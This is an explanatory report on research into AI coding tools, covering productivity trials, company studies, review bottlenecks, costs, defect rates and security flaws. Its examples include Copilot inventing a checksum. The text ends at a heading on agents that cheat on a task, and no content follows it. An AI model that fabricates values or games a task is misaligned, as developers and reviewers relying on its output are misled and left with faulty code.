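In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) used METR's published data to calculate an overall time saving of 6 per cent, then divided the tasks by the developers' forecasts. AI saved 12 per cent on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5 per cent on the rest. The developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, which supports METR's view of the bias. But TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no confidence intervals. The cut-off also selects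 longer tasks, so AI may simply have helped more with those.

TFD also estimated the saving for each developer separately, and the highest was 25 per cent. TFD then made a rough calculation that supposed half the developers and half the tasks were missing, and that they resembled the most favourable ones in the data. This brought the overall saving to about 20 per cent, which TFD did not offer as a best guess. The savings on the missing tasks can't be calculated because nobody recorded them. If they include several like the one that takes 2 hours instead of 20, the true overall figure could be well above 20 per cent.

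### What a refusal to work without AI reveals

The refusals show that working without AI had become burdensome or unpleasant enough for some developers to turn down paid work. Bowley reads them as a sign that developers have come to rely on AI so much that they won't work without it. But they don't show that anyone strictly needs it, since those who took part still completed tasks by hand.

Suppose a developer would do the task that needs 2 hours with AI and 20 without, whether or not it was in the trial. Entering it in the second trial gives them an even chance of being paid for 2 hours or 20, an average of $550. It also gives them an even chance of 18 extra hours of work, an average of 9. The developer gains only if they value an hour at less than about $61. Under the first trial's pay, the limit would have been $183. Many experienced programmers value their time at more than $61 an hour,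 so keeping such a task out of the second trial was sensible if the forecast was anywhere near correct.

But if an ordinary task takes 100 minutes by hand and 82 with AI, a developer paid $50 an hour would have to value their time at over $500 an hour for refusing the task to make financial sense. Anyone who refused to do tasks like that by hand must have expected AI to save much more than 18 per cent of their time, or disliked working without it for some other reason.

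Disliking a way of working is a good reason to avoid it. After the first trial, 69 per cent of the developers kept using Cursor, although AI had on average made them slower. Some may have kept it because they still believed it saved time. Others may have preferred two hours and 23 minutes of easier work to two hours of harder work. That benefits the developer, though not an employer who pays for the extra 23 minutes. The net value formula doesn't include how pleasant the work is.

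Habit could also lead developers to refuse to work without AI. One developer in the second trial compared going back to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. People who stop practising may also become slower at working by hand, as Becker and colleagues suggested in 2025. Suppose a job takes someone 4 hours with AI and 5 without, but after a year of relying on AI they would need 6 hours without it. A trial would then measure a saving of two hours instead of one, although the tool was no better. The second hour is a real saving for that person, but it only makes up for the skill they lost by relying on the tool.

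The trials cannot separate these reasons. Demand for AI tools also predates the agents of 2025. Microsoft's part of Cui and colleagues' study ended early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group wanted Copilot too. Copilot then did little more than complete lines of code, and the researchers could measure its benefit only very roughly. A refusal is good evidence that a developer wants the tool, but weaker evidence that it saves time, for the same reason that developers' estimates are.

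### Trials with newer models

METR considered methods that refusals would affect less, including shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay and a return to set tasks like Peng and colleagues' web server. It also considered having each person work either always or never with AI. That would stop people from picking their tasks, but would make it even harder to recruit anyone who dislikes working without AI. METR's *Notes* also list Amy Deng's attempt, published in February 2026, to use 5,305 records of METR staff working with Claude Code to find an upper limit on the gains.

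The newest trial avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, or trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. METR published this as a research note, which goes through less review than its main reports.

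The trials therefore cover several generations of AI, and measure different things:

| Trial | Period | AI tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Spring 2022 | Early Copilot | 55.8% less time on one set task |
| Cui and colleagues | September 2022 to December 2023 | Copilot, as a completion tool | 26% more pull requests a week |
| Becker and colleagues | February to June 2025 | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 19% more time on the developers' own tasks |
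| METR, second trial | From August 2025 | The latest tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex | 18% less time for returning developers, 4% less for new ones |
| METR, pilot | Published November 2026 | Fable 5 compared with Opus 4.6 | 45% less active time to reach the same result |

Unlike the other trials, the pilot compares a new model with an older one, which is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to upgrade. Multiplying the pilot's 1.8 by the gain in the second trial would not show what AI adds to working by hand, because the tasks and the people were different. Making one script run faster also suits an AI agent well, since anyone can measure the result in seconds, whereas the developers in the first trial had to satisfy reviewers who cared about documentation, tests and the conventions of a ten-year-old project.

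## AI coding agents inside companies: more code, more review

METR's second trial lost evidence because some developers would not work without AI. A company can avoid this problem by studying logs of everyone's ordinary work, which doesn't require anyone to give up the tools. But engineers choose whether to take up a new tool, and those who do may differ from their colleagues in ways that also affect their output. Several large studies in 2026 tried to correct for this selection effect. They all found that coding agents lead to more code, but the evidence that companies finish more software is much weaker.

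### Microsoft's rollout

In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers two command-line coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed the rollout from 5 January to 29 April. Microsoft's engineers had been able to use Copilot in their IDEs for several years, so the baseline is a programmer who already had an older AI tool.

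The main comparison covers engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January and had regularly merged pull requests before then. The researchers compared them with a synthetic group built from engineers who never used either agent. They randomly split these non-users into ten groups and calculated how many pull requests each group merged per engineer per day. A statistical model then found the combination of groups that best matched the future users' output over the 461 days before the rollout. The researchers used that combination's output after the rollout as a forecast of what the users would have merged without the agents.

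Suppose that before the rollout, the future users consistently merged 1.2 times as many pull requests as the non-users. If the non-users average 0.5 a day after the rollout, the forecast for the users is 0.6. If the users actually merge 0.744, the gain is 24 per cent. This comparison accounts for the users' higher initial output and for holidays and busy seasons that affect everyone.

The actual estimate was also 24.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 14.5 to 33.7 per cent. It could be wrong if something else happened in January that affected only the users, such as a deadline for a product that many of them worked on. The researchers repeated the calculation with a false rollout date, 6 October 2025, when there should have been no effect. This placebo test gave a change of −1.1 per cent, with an interval of −10.6 to 8.6 per cent. The two groups were therefore not diverging much in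 the autumn, although the interval is too wide to exclude a divergence of a few per cent. The test also cannot detect a change that began in January.

The gain lasted the whole period. It was 29.4 per cent in February and 20.0 per cent in March and April, but the intervals overlap so much that the drop may be due to chance. In an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects, the gain had disappeared by the third month. Four months is long enough to rule out novelty as the only cause of the gain at Microsoft, but too short to show whether the extra code makes later work harder.

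Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's output across different weeks. Engineers merged 15.0 per cent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50.1 per cent more when they used it on five days or more. This comparison removes lasting differences between people, such as skill, but not differences between one engineer's weeks. Someone who spends three days in planning meetings has less reason to open a coding agent and will probably merge less code, with or without AI. The researchers therefore treat these figures as an association and do not claim that the agent caused the whole difference.

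The results for the two agents show another difficulty with counting pull requests. Engineers merged 24.9 per cent more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI, against 11.4 per cent more with Claude Code, although developers elsewhere generally rated Claude Code more highly. Copilot CLI may have suited Microsoft's way of working better, since Microsoft owns GitHub. But engineers may also have used the two agents for different tasks. If they gave Claude Code the larger jobs, each pull request would contain more work and the count would understate Claude Code's value.

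All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and encourages its staff to use them. They acknowledge that this may have influenced their questions and interpretation. They also note that merged pull requests are only a stand-in for value, and that counting them favors small, frequent changes and could miss costs such as more complicated code.

Some of the engineers' comments help explain how output could rise even when an agent is slow. One senior engineer said a coding assignment often took five to ten clarifying prompts, plus several more to deal with errors, and that each round lasted 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, the clarifying prompts alone would take 50 minutes to two and a half hours. The engineer still found the agent useful because it left time to review other people's code or attend meetings.

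### Finished work at several hundred firms

Customers benefit from a pull request only once it becomes part of a working product, so *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows work beyond the pull request. Chen and Stratton, economists at Harvard, used data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version of the paper covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data include records from Jira, a program in which teams list individual tasks, called issues, and group them into larger projects, called epics. A team marks an issue as resolved once its code is in use.

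Their method, staggered difference-in-differences, compares the change at firms that have adopted a tool with the change over the same months at firms that adopt it later or never. It assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the tool.

Chen and Stratton argue that this assumption is plausible because firms take very different lengths of time to get a tool through security checks, legal approval and small trials, for reasons that have little to do with how fast they are growing. The assumption would fail if, for example, firms tended to buy coding agents just before a planned expansion.

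After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30 per cent, commits (saved sets of changes) by 20 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent. Older coding assistants had much smaller effects, of 12, 9 and 5 per cent respectively, and only their effect on commits was statistically significant. These figures are averages across everyone at a firm, including people who didn't use the tools, so the gain for each user was probably larger. For example, if half the engineers use an agent and produce 24 per cent more, the firm produces about 12 per cent more.

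Finished work rose much less than the amount of code. The estimates for resolved issues and completed epics were slightly positive but not statistically significant. The data ruled out a gain of more than 12 per cent from agents, though a gain of 5 or 6 per cent would be consistent with them. Issues might also have become larger, which would hide a real increase in finished work, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. They found no change in the average predicted time.

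The extra code slowed review. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's account of these results. The time between submitting a pull request and merging it rose by 49 per cent. The share of pull requests in which a reviewer asked for changes nearly doubled, and comments per pull request rose by 35 per cent. The share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14 per cent. About 80 per cent of the firms had an AI review tool by March 2026, but AI wrote only 23.3 per cent of the review comments.

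Chen and Stratton revised their paper on 14 November with data up to August 2026, and the new results are more favourable to the agents. Woodruff (2026) summarises them for programmers in the newsletter article *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The table compares the two versions of the paper.

| Effect of adopting coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
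| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise, and more than 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49% until merged | +56.1% until approved |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The claim that agents produce more code but no more software may therefore already be out of date. The five extra months include newer models and give firms more time to learn to use them, but the set of firms also changed, so the two columns don't isolate change over time. In both versions, finished work grew much less than the amount of code. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly in the November version.

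### Jobs and hiring

A firm could also benefit from coding agents by producing the same software with fewer people. In their August version, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment that they could attribute to AI. For agents, they ruled out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in total staff and more than 13.8 per cent in engineering staff. The engineering limit is fairly loose, since a firm with 200 engineers could have lost 27 of them because of AI without exceeding it.

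Other data suggest that AI may affect young workers first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The data cover many occupations besides programming, and the gap could exist even if the average software firm stayed the same size, because people under 26 are usually a small part of the staff.

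Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with people at 58 companies that use Claude describing few layoffs but reduced hiring. Anthropic sells Claude and interviewed its own customers, so this is weaker evidence than the payroll records. A drop in hiring also does not by itself show that the tools are worth their cost, because a firm may hire fewer people in expectation of gains it has not yet seen.

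### Why extra code may not become extra software

Writing code is only part of the work of producing software. Somebody has to decide what the program should do, and others have to review the code, test it and release it. If coding becomes faster and nothing else changes, the other steps limit the gain:

gain in output = 1 / (c/s + r × g + o) − 1

Here c, r and o are the original shares of working time spent on coding, review and everything else. Coding becomes s times as fast, and reviewing each job takes g times as long. Suppose a job originally takes 100 hours, of which 30 go to coding, 20 to review and 50 to the rest. The table shows how much more a team could finish in the same total time.

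| Coding | Review | Everything else | Total | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 20 hours | 50 hours | 100 hours | None |
| 15 hours | 20 hours | 50 hours | 85 hours | +17.6% |
| 15 hours | 30 hours | 50 hours | 95 hours | +5.3% |
| 15 hours | 35 hours | 50 hours | 100 hours | None |
| 0 hours | 20 hours | 50 hours | 70 hours | +42.9% |

Doubling the speed of coding raises output by 17.6 per cent. If review also takes 50 per cent longer, the gain falls to about 5 per cent, and if review takes 75 per cent longer, there is no gain. Even a tool that wrote code instantly would raise output by less than 50 per cent, unless it also saved time elsewhere.

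The measured 49 per cent increase in review time is in calendar time, so it does not belong in this formula. A pull request that waits overnight for a reviewer takes many hours longer to merge but adds no working time. The November version has more useful figures. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 per cent while labour spent on review rose by 43.4 per cent.

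Whether this saves time overall depends on how much time a firm previously spent on coding and on review. A team that spent 300 hours a month on coding and 200 on review would now spend 232 and 287, which is 19 more hours in total. If review had taken only 100 hours, the total would fall from 400 hours to 375. In either case the team may also finish more issues, so a small increase in hours is not necessarily a loss.

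Firms cannot easily remove the bottleneck by hiring more reviewers. In 82.8 per cent of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, and a new employee needs time to learn it. Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by approving it without much thought. He withdrew the claim after reading the paper, because reviewers at these firms were commenting more and taking longer. He still suspects that companies that pay to analyse their engineering work are more disciplined than most.

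### Can both results be true?

Merged code can increase while finished work stays nearly flat. Suppose a firm resolved 100 issues a month with 200 pull requests before it adopted agents. It now merges 246 pull requests a month, 23 per cent more, and resolves 105 issues, so each issue takes 2.34 pull requests instead of 2. If the 23 per cent rise is accurate, the August limit on finished work implies that pull requests per issue rose by about 10 per cent or more.

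Some of the extra pull requests may contain useful work that nobody listed as an issue. Engineers at Microsoft mentioned updating documents, building small tools for their teams and splitting a huge test project into five files. Such work can make later tasks easier and belongs in ΔV, the change in the value of the finished work. Others may correct mistakes in code that an agent recently wrote, or split up a change that would once have been a single pull request. The counts do not distinguish between these cases. Large projects also take months to finish, so some of the benefit may not have appeared yet.

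Data collected outside companies show a similar pattern. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier. They chose an earlier year because many people who appear not to use AI may be using it privately.

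Developers who adopted agents that work alongside them, such as Claude Code running on their own computers, wrote 741 per cent more lines of code. They opened 65 per cent more pull requests, but issued only 20 per cent more releases (packaged versions of a program for others to use). That is a small increase in releases for so much more code, but it may still be worth a good deal.

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues use an economic model in which each stage combines the work it receives from the stage before with human effort. How far more of one can make up for less of the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If the two inputs have equal weight, a single stage of the model looks like this:

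Y = (½ × X^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

Y is the stage's output, X is the code that arrives and H is the human effort available to deal with it. The power of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If X and H both start at 1, Y is also 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 per cent, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, but any weights lead to a ceiling when the elasticity is this low.

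The number of finished programs can also grow without much benefit to users. The same researchers looked at four places where people download software, including Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. More new apps appeared from the middle of 2025, with a sharp rise in those two stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. These data don't cover programs that companies write for their own use, which may be a large part of what the firms in Chen and Stratton's data produce.

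### A company that ordered its engineers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of an unnamed medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so its results are probably better than most firms could expect.

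The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. Little changed when the company issued the order. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI and kept growing as they used it more.

The order, new models and other changes in the company affected everyone at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the doubling was due to AI. He and his colleagues compared developers who used AI with developers who did not in the same month, and estimated that AI had made users about 1.5 times as productive by April 2026, measured in pull requests. Two more cautious methods gave average gains of only 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero, though these methods probably understate an effect that builds up over time. The researchers put the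 full effect on the company's output between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

The gains were uneven. Developers in the top quarter for AI use roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. High output may partly explain heavy use, because developers with more code to write have more occasions to use an agent. AI use was associated with 44 per cent more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but in older ones the increase was 12 per cent and not statistically significant. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down, also took place in large, old projects.

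The developers had to double their number of pull requests, but they do not seem to have done it by splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total number of pull requests, and longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. These checks are good evidence that the developers did not simply game the target. But the researchers had no records of finished issues, and longer pull requests are not necessarily more useful, so the company may have got much less than twice as much working software.

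Reviewers could not keep up with the increase in code. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company responded by leaving more of the reviewing to software. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a review with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

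This is closer to what Woodruff expected than to what Chen and Stratton found at the average firm. Less human review saves checking time, but it can raise the chance that a defect gets through, which is the last term in the net value formula. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not go up, so quality did not drop suddenly, but this measure can easily miss faults that appear months later.

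### What the agents cost

Companies usually pay for coding agents by the token, a short piece of text that is often only part of a word. An agent uses tokens when it reads files, plans, writes code and checks its test results, so a long task can cost far more than suggesting a few lines.

At the company with the doubling target, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Over the same period, pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times the earlier level. Claude Code therefore cost roughly $1.60 per pull request at the start and $19 at the end. These figures exclude the company's other AI tools and the time of the people involved.

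The cost of each *additional* pull request is more relevant to net value. If AI caused the entire doubling, it added 23 pull requests per developer each month, at about $37 each. If AI made developers only 1.46 times as productive, which is the researchers' main estimate before rounding, they would have submitted about 30 without it, and the 14 extra cost about $61 each. At $100 an hour, $61 pays for 37 minutes of an engineer's time. That seems cheap for a useful change to a program, but a reviewer who spends half an hour on it adds another $50.

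An engineer who works 150 hours a month at $100 an hour costs $15,000, so the company needs about 5.7 per cent more finished work to cover the $856 bill for the tool. In the example where coding speed doubles and review takes 50 per cent longer, the gain of 5.3 per cent is slightly too small. A gain of 13.7 per cent, as in the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, would cover the bill more than twice over. Their August results are compatible with either a profit or a loss at this price, although many firms in their data presumably spent less than a company with no spending limit.

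For 1,000 engineers, $856 a month each comes to more than $10 million a year. Some people spend far more. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote an April 2026 Fortune report that Meta employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The heaviest user averaged 281 billion, which could have cost Meta over $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. At the same price, 60 trillion tokens would cost $300 million. These sums assume a list price, and Meta may have paid much less. According to the Fortune headline, an employee had built the dashboard behind these figures so that colleagues could compete to use the most tokens. Fogel's warning about judging railroads by their traffic applies here, since a person can win such a competition without producing anything of value.

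### Faster models and the limits of review

None of these studies covers the models of late 2026. The data on Microsoft and on the company with the doubling target end in April 2026, and Chen and Stratton's revised data end in August. He and colleagues examined the release of three models, the newest of which was Opus 4.6. People in METR's pilot worked much faster with Fable 5, a later model.

Faster coding alone would add less and less. In the earlier example, with review time unchanged, doubling coding speed gives a gain of 17.6 per cent, tripling it gives 25 per cent, and no increase in coding speed can give more than 42.9 per cent. A newer model could make a bigger difference by writing code that people can check quickly, or by taking over some of the checking and planning. If coding speed doubles and review time halves, the gain is 33 per cent.

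Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years on this basis. As Woodruff reports it, software output in their model rises by 57.8 per cent by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4 per cent. Forecasts this far ahead depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but the gap between these two results gives managers a strong reason to speed up review. They can do this by making code easier to check, with smaller changes and better tests, or by letting one model approve what another has written. Woodruff points out that approval time falls in both cases, so a manager who looks only at approval time can't tell whether anyone still understands the code.

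## Errors in AI-written code

Counts of pull requests and lines don't show how much of the new code is faulty. An "error rate" could fill that gap, but the term can mean the share of attempts that fail, the number of defects per thousand lines, the number per merged pull request, or the harm that an average defect does. These can move in opposite directions. Suppose a team starts using a coding agent and its monthly figures change like this:

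| | By hand | With the agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines written | 10,000 | 20,000 | +100% |
| Pull requests merged | 100 | 125 | +25% |
| Defects that reach users | 50 | 80 | +60% |
| Defects per thousand lines | 5 | 4 | −20% |
| Defects per pull request | 0.5 | 0.64 | +28% |
| Average cost of a defect | 400 | 250 | −37.5% |
| Total cost of defects | 20,000 | 20,000 | None |

If a team produces twice as much code with 20 per cent fewer defects per line, its total defects rise by 60 per cent, for example from 50 to 80. A vendor could truthfully advertise the lower rate while a critic cites the higher total. Whether the team is better off depends on what the extra code does. The 30 additional defects may be acceptable if the code gives customers features they wanted, but if it only does the old work at twice the length, customers get more defects with no benefit.

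Failures per attempt differ from defects per thousand lines because many failures never reach a user. A failure that the programmer catches adds to T1 in the net value formula but not to the number of defects. All of these rates also need to be compared with human rates, since four defects per thousand lines may be more or fewer than the same team would have produced by hand.

### Mistakes that developers blame on AI

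*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed list of mistakes in AI-written code, sorted into 87 types. The researchers searched public GitHub activity from January 2022 to October 2025 for commits in which developers blamed an AI tool for a fault, with messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". Of the 914 candidates they found, only 230 were usable. Some had disappeared or were duplicates, and in many others the AI tool had found the problem instead of causing it. The researchers also read 299 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub, and interviewed 20 practitioners and researchers who use AI coding tools.

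Almost 39 per cent of the mistakes concerned what the program did. In one case, Copilot updated a script to download a newer version of OpenSSL, an encryption library. The script also contained a hash, which is used to check that the download is intact. Copilot got the version number right but made up the hash, so the script would have fetched the correct file and then rejected it. In another project, Copilot sorted the options in a poll alphabetically "for no reason", according to the developer who fixed it.

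About a quarter of the problems were errors that a compiler or similar tool would normally report, including nearly 70 uses of functions or attributes that didn't exist. Most of the rest involved code that was hard to maintain, wrong settings, poor tests, slow programs, bad documentation or faulty screen layouts. None of the eight main categories is security, probably more because developers don't notice security flaws than because models write secure code.

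Tufano and colleagues found code that took the wrong approach to the whole problem 54 times in the conversations but only 7 times in the commits. They suggest that developers seldom commit code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. If so, ordinary checking removes many of the worst mistakes before they enter a project.

The study cannot give an error rate, because the researchers searched only for mistakes that somebody had admitted or pointed out. Nobody knows how many commits in the same period contained AI-written code, or how many developers fixed such code without mentioning it. The researchers selected the conversations for phrases like "I apologize", so a high share of errors among them would mean little. They also did not run a matching search for commits that blamed a colleague.

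Eight of the 20 people interviewed thought many AI faults resembled human ones, and three compared them to junior developers' mistakes. All 20 admitted that their own instructions had caused some of their problems. Where the researchers could identify a cause from the conversations and interviews, they attributed 116 faults to the model and 70 to the request, which had usually left out a requirement.

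### Pull requests that need a later fix

Pull request records include both successes and failures, so they can be used to calculate a failure rate per attempt. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that project maintainers merged 71.5 per cent of about 33,600 pull requests that agents opened on GitHub, ranging from 43 per cent for Copilot to 83 per cent for OpenAI's Codex. Codex opened most of them, and without it the overall share merged falls to about 51 per cent. The unmerged share is a rather rough measure of failure, since maintainers also turn down good code that they don't want.

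Defects matter more to users once the code is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and compared them with human ones in the same repositories over the same length of time. The odds that a merged change would need a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote the fix in 69.6 per cent of cases. When merged, the changes that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the others, so a reviewer would have had trouble picking them out.

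Two other studies suggest the opposite. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes to the commits that seemed to have caused the bugs, and found a consistently lower share of such commits in agent pull requests than in human ones. It identified fixes by words such as "bug", "fail" and "fix" in commit messages, a crude method. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) used a simpler test on more than 60 million bug fixes. For each fix by a person, it checked who had made the previous change to the same file. Claude Code had made that change 0.33 times as often as its share of all commits would predict. The figures for two other agents, OpenHands and Aider, were 0.38 and 0.56.

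These low ratios may partly result from counting only fixes by people. Suppose agents and people each make half of a project's commits and introduce 100 bugs each. People fix all of their own bugs but only 30 of the agents', because the agents fix the other 70 themselves. Agents would then have caused 30 of the 130 bugs that people fixed, or 23 per cent. Dividing that by the agents' 50 per cent share of commits gives a ratio of 0.46, even though both wrote equally buggy code. Agents may also get easier work, such as changes to documentation, which rarely break a program.

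*Who Finishes the Job?* seems the better guide, because it counts fixes by agents and compares changes within the same projects. But maintainers chose which jobs to give agents, so a selection effect remains. The disagreement at least makes it hard to believe that merged agent code is several times as faulty as human code.

The number of code quality problems also depends on the size of the change. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) scanned 1,210 merged bug fixes by five agents for new problems of this kind. Some agents introduced many more than others, but mostly because they wrote more code, and the differences largely disappeared after the researchers divided by the amount of code changed. Maintainers still have to deal with the total, so a fix that takes 200 lines instead of 50 is worse for the project even if each line is equally good.

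### Complexity that outlasted the gain in speed

Some problems with poor code appear only when somebody has to change it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for these problems in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. Cursor's configuration files in each project showed roughly when it began using the tool. The study matched these projects with 1,380 others that used the same programming languages, had similar activity beforehand and showed no sign of using Cursor. It then compared how the two groups changed, much as Chen and Stratton did with firms. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors.

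The researchers used SonarQube, a program that scans code without running it. It flags possible bugs, security problems and code that is hard to maintain, though some of these warnings are false alarms. It also calculates a complexity score meant to reflect how hard the code is to understand.

In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months, but warnings and complexity stayed higher. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) repeated the analysis in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* for projects that began accepting pull requests from coding agents, mostly in mid-2025. They separated 401 projects with no sign of an AI IDE from 117 that had already used one. The table gives the average change after adoption in both studies.

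| | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI IDE | Agents, after an AI IDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) | +36.3% | +3.1% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |

Only projects new to AI tools stayed faster. Projects that already used an AI IDE had a short burst of activity at most, but their code complexity rose just as much.

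When He and colleagues allowed for the size of each project in the Cursor study, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9 per cent. Most of the extra warnings therefore came from having more code, as in the example at the start of this section, while some of the extra complexity seems to come from the way the code was written.

He and colleagues also found that projects slowed down after complexity or warnings increased. But they estimate that complexity would have to rise about threefold to cancel the gain from Cursor, and it rose by 42 per cent. They think some developers lost patience with Cursor and stopped using it, which would explain the lost speed better than rising complexity does. The effects on warnings and complexity were larger among projects with stronger signs of continued use.

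The results for projects that already had an AI IDE are less certain. The researchers could find only 73 suitable projects to compare with the 117. Complexity was also significantly higher two months before the first agent pull request, so agents cannot have caused that part of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences "concerning", although they don't see a steady trend.

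Both studies describe open-source projects and end in 2025, before the models of 2026. A company that requires code review might keep complexity down, or it might let agents maintain the code. If agents maintained it, code that people find hard to follow would matter less, provided the agents could still follow it.

### Security flaws in working code

Code can do everything its user asked for and still be unsafe. Suppose a program imports documents from a compressed archive. It handles ordinary archives correctly, but an attacker can make one that causes the program to write outside the intended folder and overwrite part of the system. Tests with ordinary archives won't reveal this flaw.

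Researchers noticed the problem in the earliest coding assistants. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found flaws in about 40 per cent of Copilot's completions on tasks chosen for their security risk. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, describes a later study by Perry and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it was secure. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2025 study of Python snippets from real projects, which found weaknesses in 29.5 per cent of those it examined from Copilot and similar tools. These results all come from tools that are now old.

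The measured rate of security weaknesses in AI-written code can depend heavily on the detection method. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) gives an example where an automatic scanner found the expected weakness in 18.5 per cent of Copilot's samples, while human reviewers found it in 73.8 per cent of the same samples. Newer studies therefore attack the running program. In one of them, BaxBench, attacks succeeded against around half of the generated web applications that had passed their functional tests.

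The broadest recent test is *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which is built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Each of its 450 tasks removes the affected function, the affected files or a larger part of the program. An agent must write the missing code from a description that doesn't mention security. Hidden tests then check whether the code works and whether a known attack succeeds.

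Six agents took part, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 73.6 and 91.3 per cent of their solutions worked, depending on the agent. Claude Fable 5 produced code that worked and was secure on 25.1 per cent of tasks, and the others did so on 16.4 to 24.7 per cent. So at least about two thirds of each agent's working solutions failed the security test.

This is strong evidence that working code may be insecure, but it does not mean that three quarters of AI-written code is dangerous. Every task comes from a place where a real project had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured cases with large repositories and long repairs. The original programmers' vulnerable code would have scored zero on this test because the tasks were built from their mistakes. No programmers worked from the same descriptions, so there is no fair human score. Security decisions this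 hard are also rarer in ordinary work. If they arise in 2 tasks in 100, and an agent gets three quarters of them wrong, it adds a flaw to 1.5 per cent of tasks.

Warning agents about vulnerabilities seems to help less than hoped. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes another benchmark, SusVibes, in which most working solutions were insecure even when the request contained hints about the vulnerability. Existing flaws may also spread, because models tend to follow the code they see. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which adding a secure or a vulnerable function to a request changed how secure the model's completion was. An agent reads much more of a project than a completion tool does, so it has more good and bad examples to copy.

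### Agents that cheat on a task

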